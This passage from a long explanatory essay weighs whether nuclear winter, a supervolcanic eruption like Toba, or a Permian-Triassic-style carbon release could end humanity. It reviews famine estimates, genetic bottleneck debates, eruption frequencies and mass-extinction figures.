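The last column is 6.7 billion minus the people without food, so it leaves out deaths from the explosions. The last three rows are the source of the study's best-known conclusions, that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. The war with 100 small bombs does much less harm.

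With 47 Tg of soot, 2.5 billion deaths from starvation could be avoided if countries shared food equally and people wasted none of it and ate all the crops now grown for animals. With 150 Tg, sharing could not save everyone, because the world's food supply would fall by more than 70% even if households wasted nothing.

The study leaves out some factors that would worsen the famine, such as shortages of fuel and fertiliser, sudden frosts, ultraviolet damage and the loss of pollinating insects. It also leaves out some that would ease it, including greenhouses, hardier crops and moving farms to warmer places. Xia and colleagues doubt that farmers could make all these adaptations in time for the second year.

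Governments and markets might also fail before the harvests do. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, Nick Ritchie, an international security researcher at the University of York, argues that the world's food, energy, trade and financial systems are built for efficiency rather than resilience. Even a limited nuclear war could therefore cause failures far from the explosions. These failures are a strong reason to expect a collapse after a 150 Tg war, but survivors who farm or fish for themselves depend least on these systems.

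### Would anyone survive the worst case?

In the 150 Tg case, 1.4 billion people still have enough food to live on. If the true number were 80,000, the upper end of Rodriguez's danger range, the study's estimate would be about 17,000 times too high.

Even the worst-hit countries would still have some food. The food supply in the United States would fall by 99.1%, but the remaining 0.9% could feed nearly 3 million people at 2010 levels of consumption. Fighting and unequal sharing would probably reduce that number greatly.

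Luke Oman, who co-wrote a 2007 study that simulated the 150 Tg case, is one of the few climate scientists to have estimated the chance that such a war would leave no humans alive. In a written interview, his estimate was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000.

He started with the eruption of the Toba supervolcano in Indonesia about 70,000 years ago, which he thought might have changed the climate about as much as a nuclear winter would, and for about as long. Humans survived it, though their numbers may have fallen sharply. He agreed with the interviewer that many eruptions of this size must have happened over tens of millions of years without wiping out our ancestors, and that modern technology should improve our chances further.

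Oman then treated survival in the Southern Hemisphere as the deciding factor. Smoke from Toba, near the equator, presumably spread over both hemispheres, but most of the smoke from this war would start in the north. He gave a 20–30% chance that the north would fare significantly worse than it did after Toba, but only a 1–5% chance that the south would. He expected survivors to live mainly by fishing and by farming with little fertiliser or fuel, and put the minimum viable population at 1,000 to 5,000 people.

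His figures imply considerable confidence that some people in the south would survive. If extinction is possible only when the south fares worse than it did after Toba, his estimates put the chance of extinction in that case at between 0.02% and 1%. Someone who accepted his 1–5% chance of the south faring that badly, but thought there was then a 10% chance that everyone there would die, would put the overall risk of extinction at 0.1% to 0.5%, at least ten times higher than his own estimate.

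The record of past eruptions can't justify such a low estimate by itself. If our ancestors survived 1,000 eruptions like Toba, a standard rule of thumb puts the chance of extinction in the next one at about 1 in 1,000. They would need to have survived about 10,000 for the rule to give 1 in 10,000. The rest of Oman's confidence has to come from technology and from the size and spread of today's population.

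The difference between the hemispheres may also be smaller than he assumed. In the simulation by Cheung and colleagues, the soot blocked about as much sunlight in the south as in the north after roughly two years. The south would still have an advantage, because much of the soot would be gone by then and the large southern oceans would slow the land's cooling.

Oman had never made such an estimate and said he could be wrong. Later research suggested that Toba had cooled the world less than he had assumed. He said that if Toba nearly wiped out humanity with a smaller change in climate, the risk from nuclear winter would be significantly higher. He was also unsure how much harder it is to kill 100% of people than 99%. He asked two colleagues, who called the chance of extinction "very close to 0" and "very low probability".

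Toon's lecture abstract sounds much more alarming. He puts deaths from the explosions in the hundreds of millions and says environmental change and the breakdown of society could kill ten times as many, "approaching the population of the planet". He adds that the physically similar but more extreme effects of an asteroid impact 66 million years ago contributed to the loss of about 75% of known species.

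Toon's and Oman's views may be compatible. Toon describes how many people could die, and gives no probability that everyone would. A toll that approached the world's population could still leave tens of millions of survivors. Robock, who was Oman's co-author in 2007 and Toon's in the 2022 famine study, also thinks extinction unlikely. Jeffrey Ladish estimates a less than 1% chance of extinction from a full-scale war, which is consistent with Oman's figure and with ones many times higher.

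### Islands and food without sunlight

Islands in the Southern Hemisphere offer some of the best chances of survival, since the surrounding sea would limit the cooling. In the 2022 study, Australia is one of the few countries with enough food after 150 Tg of soot. Wheat would supply almost half of its calories once trade stopped, and its simulated wheat harvest either grows or shrinks only slightly, because cooler weather suits the crop. New Zealand also does better than most. These results depend heavily on how well the crop model simulates one type of wheat, and the model leaves out killing frosts.

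Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, researchers in New Zealand, looked for island nations that could feed themselves in a severe nuclear winter, then compared them on other kinds of resilience, such as energy and manufacturing. Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu came out best. About 34 million people live in these five countries, more than 400 times the upper end of Rodriguez's danger range.

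Boyd and Wilson were less confident that these societies would keep working. New Zealand imports much of its fuel and many essential parts, so its society could break down during a long halt in trade, even with plenty of food. Australia's military ties could make it a target, and both countries might receive large numbers of refugees. These risks are mainly reasons to expect collapse, because extinction would require every island to lose nearly all its people, including those who could live by fishing and simple farming.

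Some foods need little or no sunlight. David Denkenberger, an engineer who works on feeding people after global disasters, has studied many of them with his colleagues, including mushrooms grown on wood, sugar made from plant fibre, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. In 2024 he and others simulated seaweed farming in a 150 Tg nuclear winter, and found that farms in tropical seas could grow the equivalent of 45% of the world's food demand within 9 to 14 months. Much of the seaweed would have to go to animals or fuel, partly because eating it all would give people too much iodine.

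These plans need ships, ropes, factories and cooperation, which a war might destroy. If they failed, billions more people could starve, but keeping the species alive would take far less food than feeding everyone. Feeding 80,000 people 1,911 calories a day takes about 16,000 tonnes of grain a year, so a ten-year winter would require 160,000 tonnes, roughly the cargo of two or three large grain ships. Assuming that people eat all stored food in the first year is reasonable when estimating how many would starve, but for extinction this would have to be true of every store in the world, including those held by isolated or well-defended groups.

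## Could a supervolcanic eruption end humanity?

A supervolcanic eruption would dim the Sun much as smoke from burning cities would, but with droplets of acid instead of soot. The largest eruption of the past two million years, at Toba on the Indonesian island of Sumatra, happened about 74,000 years ago, when modern humans were already living in Africa. Some scientists have argued that it nearly wiped them out. Most of the evidence is now against this, but that evidence concerns small groups of foragers, while a similar eruption today would affect eight billion people who depend on farming and trade.

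### How an eruption cools the planet

Magma contains sulphur, much of which escapes as sulphur dioxide gas during an eruption. If the gas reaches the stratosphere, it turns into tiny droplets of sulphuric acid, or sulphate particles, which reflect sunlight into space. The droplets heat the air around them much less than soot does, so they don't keep rising, and most fall out within a few years. The cooling lasts longer than the droplets because the oceans take longer to warm up again.

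Ten times as much sulphur causes less than ten times as much cooling, because droplets in a denser cloud collide and merge more often, so they grow larger. The same mass of acid blocks less light as a few large droplets than as many small ones, and large droplets also fall faster. If ten times the mass went into the same number of droplets, each would be 2.15 times as wide (the cube root of ten), and together they would intercept only about 4.6 times as much light.

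Black, Lamarque and colleagues found an even weaker response in *Global climate disruption and regional climate shelters after the Toba supereruption*. They ran a climate model 42 times, using two amounts of sulphur dioxide and varying the season of the eruption and the state of the climate beforehand. The smaller amount is about ten times what Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put into the stratosphere in 1991.

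| Sulphur dioxide | Peak global cooling | Cooling in the worst-hit northern regions | Global rainfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 Tg | 2.3°C | 4–5°C | Mostly within its natural range |
| 2,000 Tg | 4.1°C | 8–10°C | Well below normal for about five years |

Releasing ten times as much sulphur made the peak cooling only 1.8 times as large, but it had more effect on how long the cold lasted. After the larger release, the world stayed more than 2°C colder than normal for up to five years and was still about 1°C colder after ten.

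Nobody knows how much sulphur Toba released. Published estimates run from 70 to 6,600 Tg of sulphur dioxide. The size of the eruption is a poor guide because some magmas hold far more sulphur than others. Oleson (2015), in *Lake sediments suggest mild volcanic winter after massive Toba eruption*, gives a volume of up to 5,000 cubic kilometres for Toba and 160 for Tambora, which erupted in Indonesia in 1815. Yet Yost, Jackson and colleagues (2018), in *Subdecadal phytolith and charcoal records from Lake Malawi, East Africa*, conclude from studies of the rock that Toba released 50 to 100 Tg, not much more than Tambora. Black and colleagues chose 2,000 Tg as an extreme case and accept that it may be far too high.

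The size of the droplets is also uncertain. According to NASA, earlier studies estimated that a supereruption would cool the planet by 2°C to 8°C, but a team from its Goddard Institute and Columbia University found that the cooling would probably not exceed 1.5°C even for the most powerful eruptions. No supereruption has happened since scientists began measuring the stratosphere, so there are no observations to settle the question.

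### The bottleneck hypothesis

In 1998 the anthropologist Stanley Ambrose proposed that Toba caused a population bottleneck, a sharp fall in numbers that reduces the genetic diversity of later generations. Genetic studies suggested that the human population had been small at some time between 100,000 and 50,000 years ago, and Toba erupted within that period. Ambrose argued that a volcanic winter killed most modern humans and that the largest groups of survivors were in the tropics, especially equatorial Africa. In the usual version of the hypothesis, the winter lasted six years and reduced the effective population to fewer than 10,000.

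Ambrose also linked the eruption to a much longer cold period. A University of Illinois account of his later work describes an "Instant Ice Age" that lasted about 1,800 years, with temperatures up to 16°C lower. UCAR's *The Toba mega-eruption, global cooling, and human evolution* reports simulations suggesting that Toba could have caused a volcanic winter of at least a decade, harsh enough to contribute to a bottleneck, but probably not an ice age.

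The evidence for the long cold period has since weakened. Yost and colleagues point out that the northern hemisphere began to cool a few hundred years before the eruption. Oppenheimer (2002) notes in *Limited global change due to the largest known Quaternary eruption* that the ice cores show a comparable cold period earlier. Researchers have tested the remaining claim, that the eruption caused a volcanic winter of several years, with lake mud, stone tools, climate models and genes.

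### Lake mud

Lake Malawi in East Africa lies about 7,300 kilometres from Toba, but its bed contains microscopic glass from the eruption. Researchers can use the glass to find the eruption's layer in cores drilled from the lake floor, then compare the mud just below it with the mud just above. Surface cooling of a few degrees should have mixed the lake's water layers and changed which species thrived, but a 2015 study of plankton, algae and fly larvae found only minor changes, well within the usual range.

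Yost and colleagues examined charcoal and phytoliths, microscopic silica particles that plants leave behind. Their samples were spaced about eight or nine years apart and covered the century before the eruption and the two centuries after it. At low elevations they found no unusual change in trees or grasses. Some mountain plants died, and a spike in local charcoal and drought-tolerant grasses suggested a dry spell. In Jensen's *No Volcanic Winter in East Africa From Ancient Toba Eruption* (2018), Yost says that people near the lake could have moved to lower land, where there was little or no cooling.

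Before Yost's paper appeared, Ambrose raised two objections to the lake studies. The first was that a large, deep lake warms and cools slowly, so it might barely respond to a short cold spell. This is a weak objection to Yost's evidence, which comes mostly from plants that grew on land. The second was that the mud built up at only about a centimetre every 27 years and the Toba glass is spread through about two centimetres, so six years of severe cold could be lost in an average over about 55 years. Lily Jackson, who led the 2015 study, accepted that brief cooling of less than about 4°C might have left no sign, but thought that anything severe enough to disrupt life on land would have. Her reply is more convincing for plants, since a forest killed by a volcanic winter would take decades to grow back, but the cores cover only one part of Africa.

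### Stone tools and sheltered regions

Archaeologists have found traces of Toba at places where people were living at the time. *Humanity May Have Flourished After Supervolcano Eruption* (Kwon) describes a 2018 study of two sites on the southern coast of South Africa, where people seem to have lived through the eruption and perhaps even thrived. At Shinfa-Metema 1 in north-western Ethiopia, Kappelman and colleagues (2024) found that dry seasons grew harsher around the time of the eruption and people ate more fish, probably because shrinking pools made fish easier to catch. In India, similar stone tools lie both below and above the ash.

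These sites show that some groups survived, but not what share of the population did. A camp that people left for ten years and then reoccupied would probably look as if they had never left. It is also unclear whether modern humans or an earlier human species made the Indian tools. Ambrose and the geologist Martin Williams argued that India suffered badly, with grassland or open woodland replacing forest after the eruption.

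Simulations by Black and colleagues help explain how a severe eruption could leave so little trace in Africa. Even with 2,000 Tg of sulphur dioxide, the chance that the annual average temperature would fall by more than 4°C was under 5% across nearly all of sub-Saharan Africa and India. In the interiors of North America and Asia, the chance was close to 100%. The oceans kept the south warmer, and in most runs more of the sulphate cloud lay over the north. India might have lost much of its rain, however. So Toba may have changed the climate drastically in places where few or no modern humans lived.

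The African evidence can't settle how severe the Toba eruption was, because its effects on Africa are fairly mild in both of the cases that Black and colleagues simulated. Europe would be a better test, because Neanderthals lived there and Europe cools by up to 10°C in the extreme case. In *The so-called Toba bottleneck simply didn't happen*, the anthropologist John Hawks says that Neanderthals show no obvious fall in numbers at that time, and they survived for roughly another 30,000 years. Black and colleagues, however, think the European evidence is too sparse to judge how the eruption affected Neanderthals.

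### How genes record population size

If we trace any two copies of a gene back far enough, they meet in a single ancestral copy. In a population of effective size Nₑ, the chance that they meet in any one generation is 1/(2Nₑ), so they take an average of 2Nₑ generations to meet. Mutations build up along both lines of descent. If μ is the chance of a mutation at each DNA letter in each generation, the share of letters that differ between the two copies is on average

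π = 2 × 2Nₑ × μ = 4Nₑμ

Two copies of the human genome differ at about one letter in 1,000, and the mutation rate is about 1.25 × 10⁻⁸ per letter per generation, which gives an effective population size of about 20,000. This is a kind of average over hundreds of thousands of years, and the actual number of people could have been much larger.

To estimate how a population's size changed, geneticists work out when different stretches of DNA last shared an ancestor. If unusually many of these ancestors date from the same period, the population was probably small then. Another method uses the site frequency spectrum, a count of how many people in a sample carry each genetic variant, because a bottleneck changes the balance between rare and common variants.

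A short crash leaves very little trace. The share of pairs that meet during a bottleneck lasting *t* generations is

1 − (1 − 1/(2Nₑ))ᵗ

A thousand years is about 40 generations. If Toba had held the effective population at 10,000 for that long, only about 0.2% of pairs of gene copies would have traced back to a common ancestor within that period. Because such a brief crash would hardly have reduced genetic diversity, genetic data cannot rule out a severe loss of life that lasted a few years or generations. For the same reason, the low diversity that inspired the Toba hypothesis can't be evidence for such a loss.

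The timing also fits badly. Yost and colleagues reviewed the genetic studies and found no bottleneck near 74,000 years ago. They describe a population that was always fairly small and shrank from around 150,000 to 30,000 years ago. Several studies date a bottleneck to about 50,000 years ago and attribute it to the small number of people who left Africa, not to mass deaths. Gathorne-Hardy and Harcourt-Smith (2003) had made a similar point, comparing the population's history to a short bottle with a very long neck. Ambrose (2003) replied that virtually all the studies of past population size had found a significant bottleneck in the late Pleistocene, the period that includes Toba. Even if so, that period covers more than 100,000 years, and his hypothesis requires a bottleneck about 74,000 years ago.

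### A much older bottleneck

Hu, Hao and colleagues (2023) proposed a separate, much earlier near-extinction in *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck*. They analysed the genomes of 3,154 living people with a new method called FitCoal and concluded that our ancestors numbered only about 1,280 breeding individuals between roughly 930,000 and 813,000 years ago. This bottleneck would have affected earlier humans, long before *Homo sapiens*, and ended almost 740,000 years before Toba erupted.

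The bottleneck would have lasted nearly 4,900 generations, which should have left a very strong signal. By the formula above, about 85% of the pairs of gene copies that had not already met would have met during it. Other methods have failed to find this signal, and Lawler (2023) quotes a scientist who said population geneticists were "pretty much unanimous" that the study was unconvincing. The Natural History Museum's *Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash* also notes that fossils of that age have turned up around the world, so any crash may have been local.

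Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024), in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, tested the bottleneck claim most directly. They were suspicious because Hu's team had found the bottleneck in Africans but not in other people, although the two groups shared nearly all their ancestors until less than 100,000 years ago. They designed a hypothetical population history with only a mild decline that produced almost the same site frequency spectrum as Hu's severe bottleneck. From the mild history's spectrum, FitCoal wrongly inferred a severe bottleneck. Two methods that use more of the information in the genome came much closer to the mild history. Cousins and Durvasula (2025), in *Insufficient Evidence for a Severe Bottleneck in Humans*, found that a model with the bottleneck fitted the real data worse than one without it.

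Another possibility is that our ancestors never formed one well-mixed population. *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure* describes a model in which two populations separated about 1.5 million years ago and merged again about 290,000 years ago. This model explains modern genomes much better than a model with a single mixed population. Many methods assume a single population, so in their results a separation can look like a change in population size.

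Some of Hu's co-authors have defended the result. In *Severe bottleneck of ancient Homo populations* (2026), Zhou, Zhou and colleagues ran ten billion simulations to compare FitCoal with mushi, a program its critics had used. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Ancient Bottleneck of Homo Populations Shown by High-precision Computation and Fossil Evidence* (2026), FitCoal agreed with the simulations in 194 of 215 categories, while mushi's errors were far larger. FitCoal also recovered a bottleneck from simulated data that contained one, and the team now reports no significant difference between Africans and other people.

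This answers the objection about Africans, if it holds up, and it is a fair criticism of mushi. It doesn't fully answer Deng and colleagues, who objected that FitCoal finds bottlenecks that are not there, because it tests only whether FitCoal can find a real one. The geneticist Aylwyn Scally doubts that any such method can work that far back. In Taub's *Did Humans Almost Go Extinct 900,000 Years Ago?* (2024), he says that genetic differences between living people reveal very little about anything earlier than about 200,000 years ago. The bottleneck remains possible, but the evidence for it is weak.

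### How often supereruptions happen

The most recent supereruption was Ōruanui, in New Zealand, about 25,300 years ago. Rougier and colleagues (2018) estimated from the geological record that supereruptions happen about once every 17,000 years, with a plausible range of 5,200 to 48,000 years. That implies a chance of about 1 in 170 per century. For eruptions the size of Toba, which was among the largest, they estimated one every 60,000 to 6 million years, or a chance of between 1 in 600 and 1 in 60,000 per century.

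Eruptions that release as much sulphur as Toba might have are probably more common than eruptions of Toba's size, because some smaller volcanoes are rich in sulphur. Vettoretti and colleagues (2026) estimate that an eruption releasing the equivalent of about 320 Tg of sulphur dioxide happens roughly every 5,000 years, which gives a 1% to 3% chance of one by 2100. That amount of sulphur dioxide is more than the lower of the two amounts that Black and colleagues simulated for Toba.

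Volcanologists doubt that a single eruption of any of these sizes could cause human extinction, and the simulations support this view. Even in the extreme case, the southern hemisphere as a whole had a near-zero chance of cooling by more than 4°C. More than a billion people live in sub-Saharan Africa today, and famine would have to kill over 99.99% of them to leave fewer than 80,000, the upper end of Rodriguez's danger range.

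Our ancestors' survival of Toba is weaker evidence that humanity would survive a worse disaster, such as the nuclear winter that Luke Oman compared it with. The nuclear winter simulation with 150 Tg of soot cools the world more than twice as much as the most extreme Toba simulation.

### Could the cold last for centuries?

If an eruption could cool the planet for centuries, survivors would have to do more than wait for the sky to clear. A 2026 study led by Alice Paine of the University of Basel suggests that some eruptions have caused cooling that long. SNSF's *How volcanic eruptions threw the climate out of balance* reports that her team compared 51 major eruptions with about 22 cold phases, some lasting several centuries, during the past 12,000 years. More than 80% of the glacier advances in that time coincided with at least one eruption, within the uncertainty of the dates.

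Paine proposes that the sulphate cools the north for a few years, which lets Arctic sea ice spread. The ice reduces the heat passing from the ocean to the air and alters ocean currents, and the tropical rain belt shifts south. These changes reinforce one another long after the sulphate has gone. With an eruption every 235 years on average, some would coincide with glacier advances by chance, but the team tested for this with simulations, and Paine is confident that chance isn't the explanation.

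Ocean currents may also have amplified the effects of eruptions during the last ice age. Schreiber (2026), in *Ice age volcanoes linked to ancient Atlantic current shutdowns*, describes a Niels Bohr Institute study that found extreme eruptions could disrupt the Atlantic circulation that carries warm water north. Greenland's climate was unstable at the time, with temperature jumps of up to 15°C within a few decades, according to NERSC's *Volcanic eruptions linked to abrupt climate changes during the last ice age*.

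The two supereruptions with the best records did not cause long cold periods. Ice cores show no thousand-year cold period after Los Chocoyos, in Guatemala, which erupted about 79,500 years ago and released unusually large amounts of sulphur. Ōruanui probably cooled the world sharply for a short time but did not shift the climate for long. The state of the oceans and sea ice may therefore matter more than the size of the eruption. Paine says researchers disagree about whether today's warming climate would be easier or harder to disturb. Either way, people lived through all 22 cold phases of the past 12,000 years, and farming spread across much of the world during that time.

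### Harvests, trade and power

Foragers could respond to a bad year by moving or eating different species. Most people today can't do either, because they depend on a few crops, grown largely in the northern interiors that would cool the most, and on the ships, fuel and money that bring food to them.

Tambora's sulphate lowered temperatures by several degrees in some regions in 1816, the "Year Without a Summer", and harvests failed in many countries. The cold lasted only about a year, and the world had roughly a billion people, most of whom grew their own food. After a Toba-like eruption, the cold could last for five years or more, but the world's grain stocks could fully replace harvests for only months. Harvests would shrink rather than stop, and some tropical regions would stay warm enough to farm. But India, which might have sheltered early humans from the cold, now has more than 1.4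 billion people, many of whom rely on the monsoon.

Trade would probably suffer before the food ran out, as governments banned exports to protect their own people. Volcanic ash also clogs water treatment plants, can short-circuit power lines when wet, and damages jet engines. In 2010 a small Icelandic eruption led to the cancellation of about 100,000 flights. Toba lies beside the Strait of Malacca, one of the world's busiest shipping routes, and its ash fell across much of southern Asia.

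An eruption would not directly cause a worldwide collapse in Rodriguez's sense. Unlike in a large nuclear war, power stations, factories and governments far from the ash would still be working. Those factories could help produce the seaweed and other resilient foods that Denkenberger and his colleagues study. Governments would also have a little time to act, since the cooling in the simulations peaked between 6 and 30 months after the eruption. A worldwide collapse would therefore depend mainly on how people responded, especially on whether hungry countries kept trading or went to war.

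## What does the Permian-Triassic extinction tell us about human survival?

The worst mass extinction on record, about 252 million years ago, also began with volcanic eruptions, though of a very different kind from Toba's. It wiped out most species in the sea and many on land, and writers often use it as a warning about our own future. Otchere (2026), in *The Great Dying offers a warning for a world ignoring climate collapse*, asks whether we are "doomed within the next fifty years" or have many centuries left. The extinction is good evidence that the Earth can become hostile to most animals, but much weaker evidence about whether one species that lives on every continent and stores its food would die out.

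### From Siberian lava to dying seas

The volcanoes were in Siberia, where a flood basalt, a long-lasting outpouring of runny lava, left a region of volcanic rock called the Siberian Traps. It covers 6 million square kilometres, more than three-quarters the size of Australia. According to *Centennial scale sequences of environmental deterioration preceded the end-Permian mass extinction*, the eruptions lasted at least 900,000 years, but most of the extinctions in the sea took only about 60,000.

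Underground magma may explain why the losses were so concentrated. At about the time of the extinction, the magma went from mainly erupting as lava to mainly spreading underground in sheets, called sills, between layers of sediment. The sills heated coal and other organic matter in the sediment, which released carbon dioxide and methane in addition to the gas from the magma itself.

Cui, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Massive and rapid predominantly volcanic CO2 emission during the end-Permian mass extinction*, estimated how much carbon was released from chemical traces of algae in rock drilled off northern Norway. Sources of carbon contain different proportions of a heavier form of it, so the traces changed as new carbon entered the sea. A model of the ocean and atmosphere fitted the traces best when volcanoes and heated sediments released about 36,000 gigatonnes (billion tonnes) of carbon,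 most of it within 15,000 years and between 53% and 77% of it from magma. Carbon dioxide rose from about 440 parts per million, close to today's level, to over 7,000. An earlier study put the peak at about 4,400, and Cui's team warns against relying too much on records from a single site.

The extra carbon dioxide warmed the planet by roughly 10°C. Near the equator, the sea warmed from 21°C to 36°C in at most 37,000 years, according to records from China cited by Bagherpour, Ardakani and colleagues (2026) in *Habitability at the edge of the redox boundary*.

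Warm water holds less oxygen. Heavier rain in the far north also covered the ocean there with fresh water. Because fresh water is lighter than salt water, less of it sank, and this slowed the currents that carry oxygen to the depths. In Cui's model, the oxygen near the seabed ran out after about 10,000 years. In *The great catastrophe*, a review of the causes, Wignall and Bond (2023) describe signs of oxygen loss in rocks that formed everywhere from shallow coastal seas to the deep ocean floor.

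Animals also need more oxygen when they are warm. Penn, Deutsch and colleagues (2018), in *Temperature-dependent hypoxia explains biogeography and severity of end-Permian marine mass extinction*, combined a climate model with a measure called the metabolic index, the ratio of the oxygen an animal can take in to the oxygen it needs at rest. In simplified form,

Φ = A × P / e^(−E/kT)

P is the oxygen pressure in the water, T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant, and A and E depend on the species. If Φ falls below 1, the animal can't survive for long, and most species need a Φ several times higher to feed and breed. With a typical E of 0.4 electronvolts, warming the water from 15°C to 25°C raises an animal's need for oxygen by about 70%. If the oxygen pressure also falls by 40%, an animal's Φ drops from 3 to about 1. Penn and colleagues concluded that heat and oxygen loss together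 could account for more than half of the marine extinction.

In July 2026 a team led from Stanford University reported a direct test of whether warm, oxygen-poor water caused the extinction. They put living relatives of animals from before and after the extinction in chambers and measured how their oxygen use changed as the water warmed. They compared 38 species, according to Cockerill (2026), in *Earth's Biggest Mass Extinction Reveals Chilling Parallels to Today's World*. Nine belonged to groups that dominated the earlier seas, such as the clam-like brachiopods, and 29 to groups that took over later, such as clams and snails. Differences in how the groups coped with warm, oxygen-poor water matched which groups had died out. Stanford University (2026) quotes the senior author, Erik Sperling, calling the study "the final nail in the coffin" on the question of cause. The study is strong evidence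 about sea animals, but the oxygen shortage that killed them was in the water, so it can't show how air-breathing animals would fare.

Acidification is a less certain cause. Carbon dioxide makes seawater more acidic, and in Cui's model the pH of surface water fell from 8.3 to 7.2, a nearly thirteenfold rise in acidity. That would have made it harder for many animals to build shells. Wignall and Bond think the chemical evidence conflicts, and they place more weight on heat and lack of oxygen.

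On land, forests died, fires became more frequent and soil washed into the sea. The timing varied widely. *Age and pattern of the southern high-latitude continental end-Permian extinction* dates the collapse of eastern Australia's forests to about 370,000 years before the marine extinction, while *Warming, thresholds and extinctions* (Raia, Castiglione and colleagues, 2026) concludes that land species generally suffered later and less than marine ones. About 70% of land vertebrate families disappeared. For a time, few four-legged animals lived in a belt around the equator, though researchers disagree about how wide the belt was and how long it lasted.

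### Why estimates run from 80% to 96%

*The timing and nature of marine ecosystem recovery*, published in January 2026, puts the loss of marine animal species at 81% to 94%. Other researchers give 80% to 90%, or "up to 96%". Readers are still most likely to see the highest figure, which appears, for example, in Stanford University's *Researchers confirm cause of Earth's biggest mass extinction* and in Discover Magazine.

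Fossils often don't preserve enough detail to tell similar species apart, so palaeontologists count the genera (groups of related species) that disappeared and then estimate how many species died. According to *Forty years later*, a review of the largest mass extinctions, one analysis found that 56% of marine genera disappeared, but there is no fully secure way to convert such a figure into a number of species.

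A simple model shows why the answer varies so much. A genus disappears only when all its species do. If each species has the same chance s of dying out, and every genus has n species, the share of genera lost is sⁿ. For 56% of genera to disappear, s must be about 82% with three species per genus, 89% with five, and 96% with fourteen.

The 96% was the upper limit of David Raup's 1979 estimate, which used a similar method on larger groups, families and orders. The method assumes that species die at random, but whole groups of vulnerable species tend to die together, so fewer species have to die to eliminate the same number of genera. In 2016, Steven Stanley corrected for this, excluded species that would have died out anyway, and estimated the loss at about 81%.

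### A flood basalt is not a supereruption

The eruptions linked to the Permian-Triassic extinction differ greatly from a supervolcanic eruption in size, speed and effect on the climate, although people sometimes cite the extinction as evidence of what a supervolcano could do.

| | Toba | Siberian Traps |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Up to 5,000 cubic kilometres | Millions of cubic kilometres |
| Duration | Days to weeks | At least 900,000 years |
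| Main effect on climate | Cooling from sulphate, for years | Warming from carbon dioxide, for over a million years |

If the Siberian Traps released 3 million cubic kilometres, that would be 600 times the volume of Toba. Spread evenly over 900,000 years, it would be about 3.3 cubic kilometres a year, so the Traps would have needed 1,500 years to match what Toba erupted in a few weeks. The Traps actually erupted in pulses, but a flood basalt is still much larger and slower than a supereruption.

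The Siberian eruptions mainly warmed the climate, whereas a supereruption would mainly cool it. The Siberian eruptions also released sulphur and probably caused some short volcanic winters, but Wignall and Bond think these are an unlikely cause of the extinction because each would have lasted less than a few decades and the evidence for rapid warming is overwhelming. A supereruption also releases carbon dioxide, but far too little to cause similar warming.

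New flood basalts begin roughly once every 20 to 30 million years, at irregular intervals, so the chance of one beginning in a given century is about 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 300,000. Even if one began tomorrow, its worst warming would probably take thousands of years to arrive.

### Species lost and people killed

A loss of 90% of species doesn't mean that 90% of animals died. Suppose an island has ten species of bird, nine with 10,000 members each and one with 10 million. A disease that wiped out the nine rarer species would destroy 90% of the species but less than 1% of the birds. A storm that killed 99% of every species would kill far more birds, but it would leave at least 100 members of each species, so all ten might recover.

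So we can't use the Permian-Triassic figures to estimate what share of humanity would die in a similar disaster. They also don't imply a 90% chance of human extinction. That would follow only if humans were as vulnerable as a typical marine species of the time. Unlike such a species, we breathe air, live in climates from deserts to the Arctic, and can change what we eat and how we shelter within a generation.

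However, being widespread and numerous would not be enough by itself. In the interview *Mass extinctions, their causes and consequences*, the palaeontologists Douglas Erwin and Shuzhong Shen point out that the marine fossil record mostly contains species that were abundant, had hard shells and lived across wide areas of shallow sea. We would expect these species to be the hardest to wipe out, but most of them died out. The heat and lack of oxygen affected nearly the whole ocean at once, so their many separate populations gave them little protection.

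Our own ancestors came close to disappearing too. Mammals descend from therapsids, and *Distributions of extinction times from fossil ages and tree topologies* cites a count in which only 3 of 41 therapsid genera survived. The true number was higher, because some survivors left no fossils from the period just after the extinction.

The marine species that survived often happened to suit the new conditions. Stanford University (2025) describes a study that placed simulated species, based on experiments with living clams, snails and other animals, in a model of the end-Permian ocean. The study found that the change in climate could explain why the same few groups then spread almost everywhere. Humans would have an advantage because they can change their surroundings, for example with irrigation and cooling, as long as enough of their technology lasted.

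### A disaster spread over thousands of years

The marine extinction lasted an estimated 60,000 years, plus or minus 48,000. Sixty thousand years is about 2,400 human generations. Researchers disagree about whether the losses came in one pulse, in two, or over an interval of up to 200,000 years. In southern China, the best-studied region, Wignall and Bond describe two pulses. The first eliminated about 60% of species, perhaps in as little as 1,000 years. About 55,000 years later, the second eliminated about 70% of the species then present. Together, the two pulses would have eliminated about 88% of the original species if no new ones had appeared in between.

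Even 1,000 years is 40 generations, far longer than the few years of a nuclear winter. People who had to move 5,500 kilometres towards a pole over 15,000 years would need to move less than 400 metres a year on average. Land animals moved polewards after the extinction without any planning. Some of the deaths may have come much faster than these averages suggest, since we can't detect a few terrible years within a long period of warming in rocks of this age. Raia and colleagues cite recent work that identifies extreme El Niño events as a cause, and these could have brought severe heat and drought within a single lifetime.

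Defences such as stored food could carry people through ten years of darkness, but not through a hot climate that lasted over a million years. Normally, rain dissolves rock and draws carbon dioxide out of the air, and this speeds up as the planet warms. *Depressed chemical weathering inhibited climate stabilization after the end-Permian biocrisis*, published in October 2026, finds that this process was unusually weak after the extinction, which delayed cooling. *Thallium Isotopes Across the Smithian‐Spathian Boundary* (2026) estimates that biodiversity took 1 to 8 million years to recover. Human survivors would have to farm or forage in the new climate permanently, probably at high latitudes.

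### Carbon release then and now

The comparison is strongest on carbon. Sperling says in Discover Magazine that the extinction began in a world much like ours, with a fairly cool and well-oxygenated ocean. Volcanoes and heated sediments then released a vast amount of carbon, as people are now doing by burning fossil fuels.

People now release about 10 gigatonnes of carbon a year, which is faster than the peak rate during the extinction. Cui and colleagues put that peak at 4.5 gigatonnes a year, and an earlier study put it at only 0.7, so today's emissions are about 2 to 14 times the ancient peak. The table adds the Paleocene-Eocene Thermal Maximum, a smaller warming event about 56 million years ago that also followed large volcanic eruptions.

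| | Highest rate (gigatonnes of carbon a year) | Total (gigatonnes of carbon) |
|---|---|---|
| Permian-Triassic extinction | 0.7–4.5 | About 36,000 |
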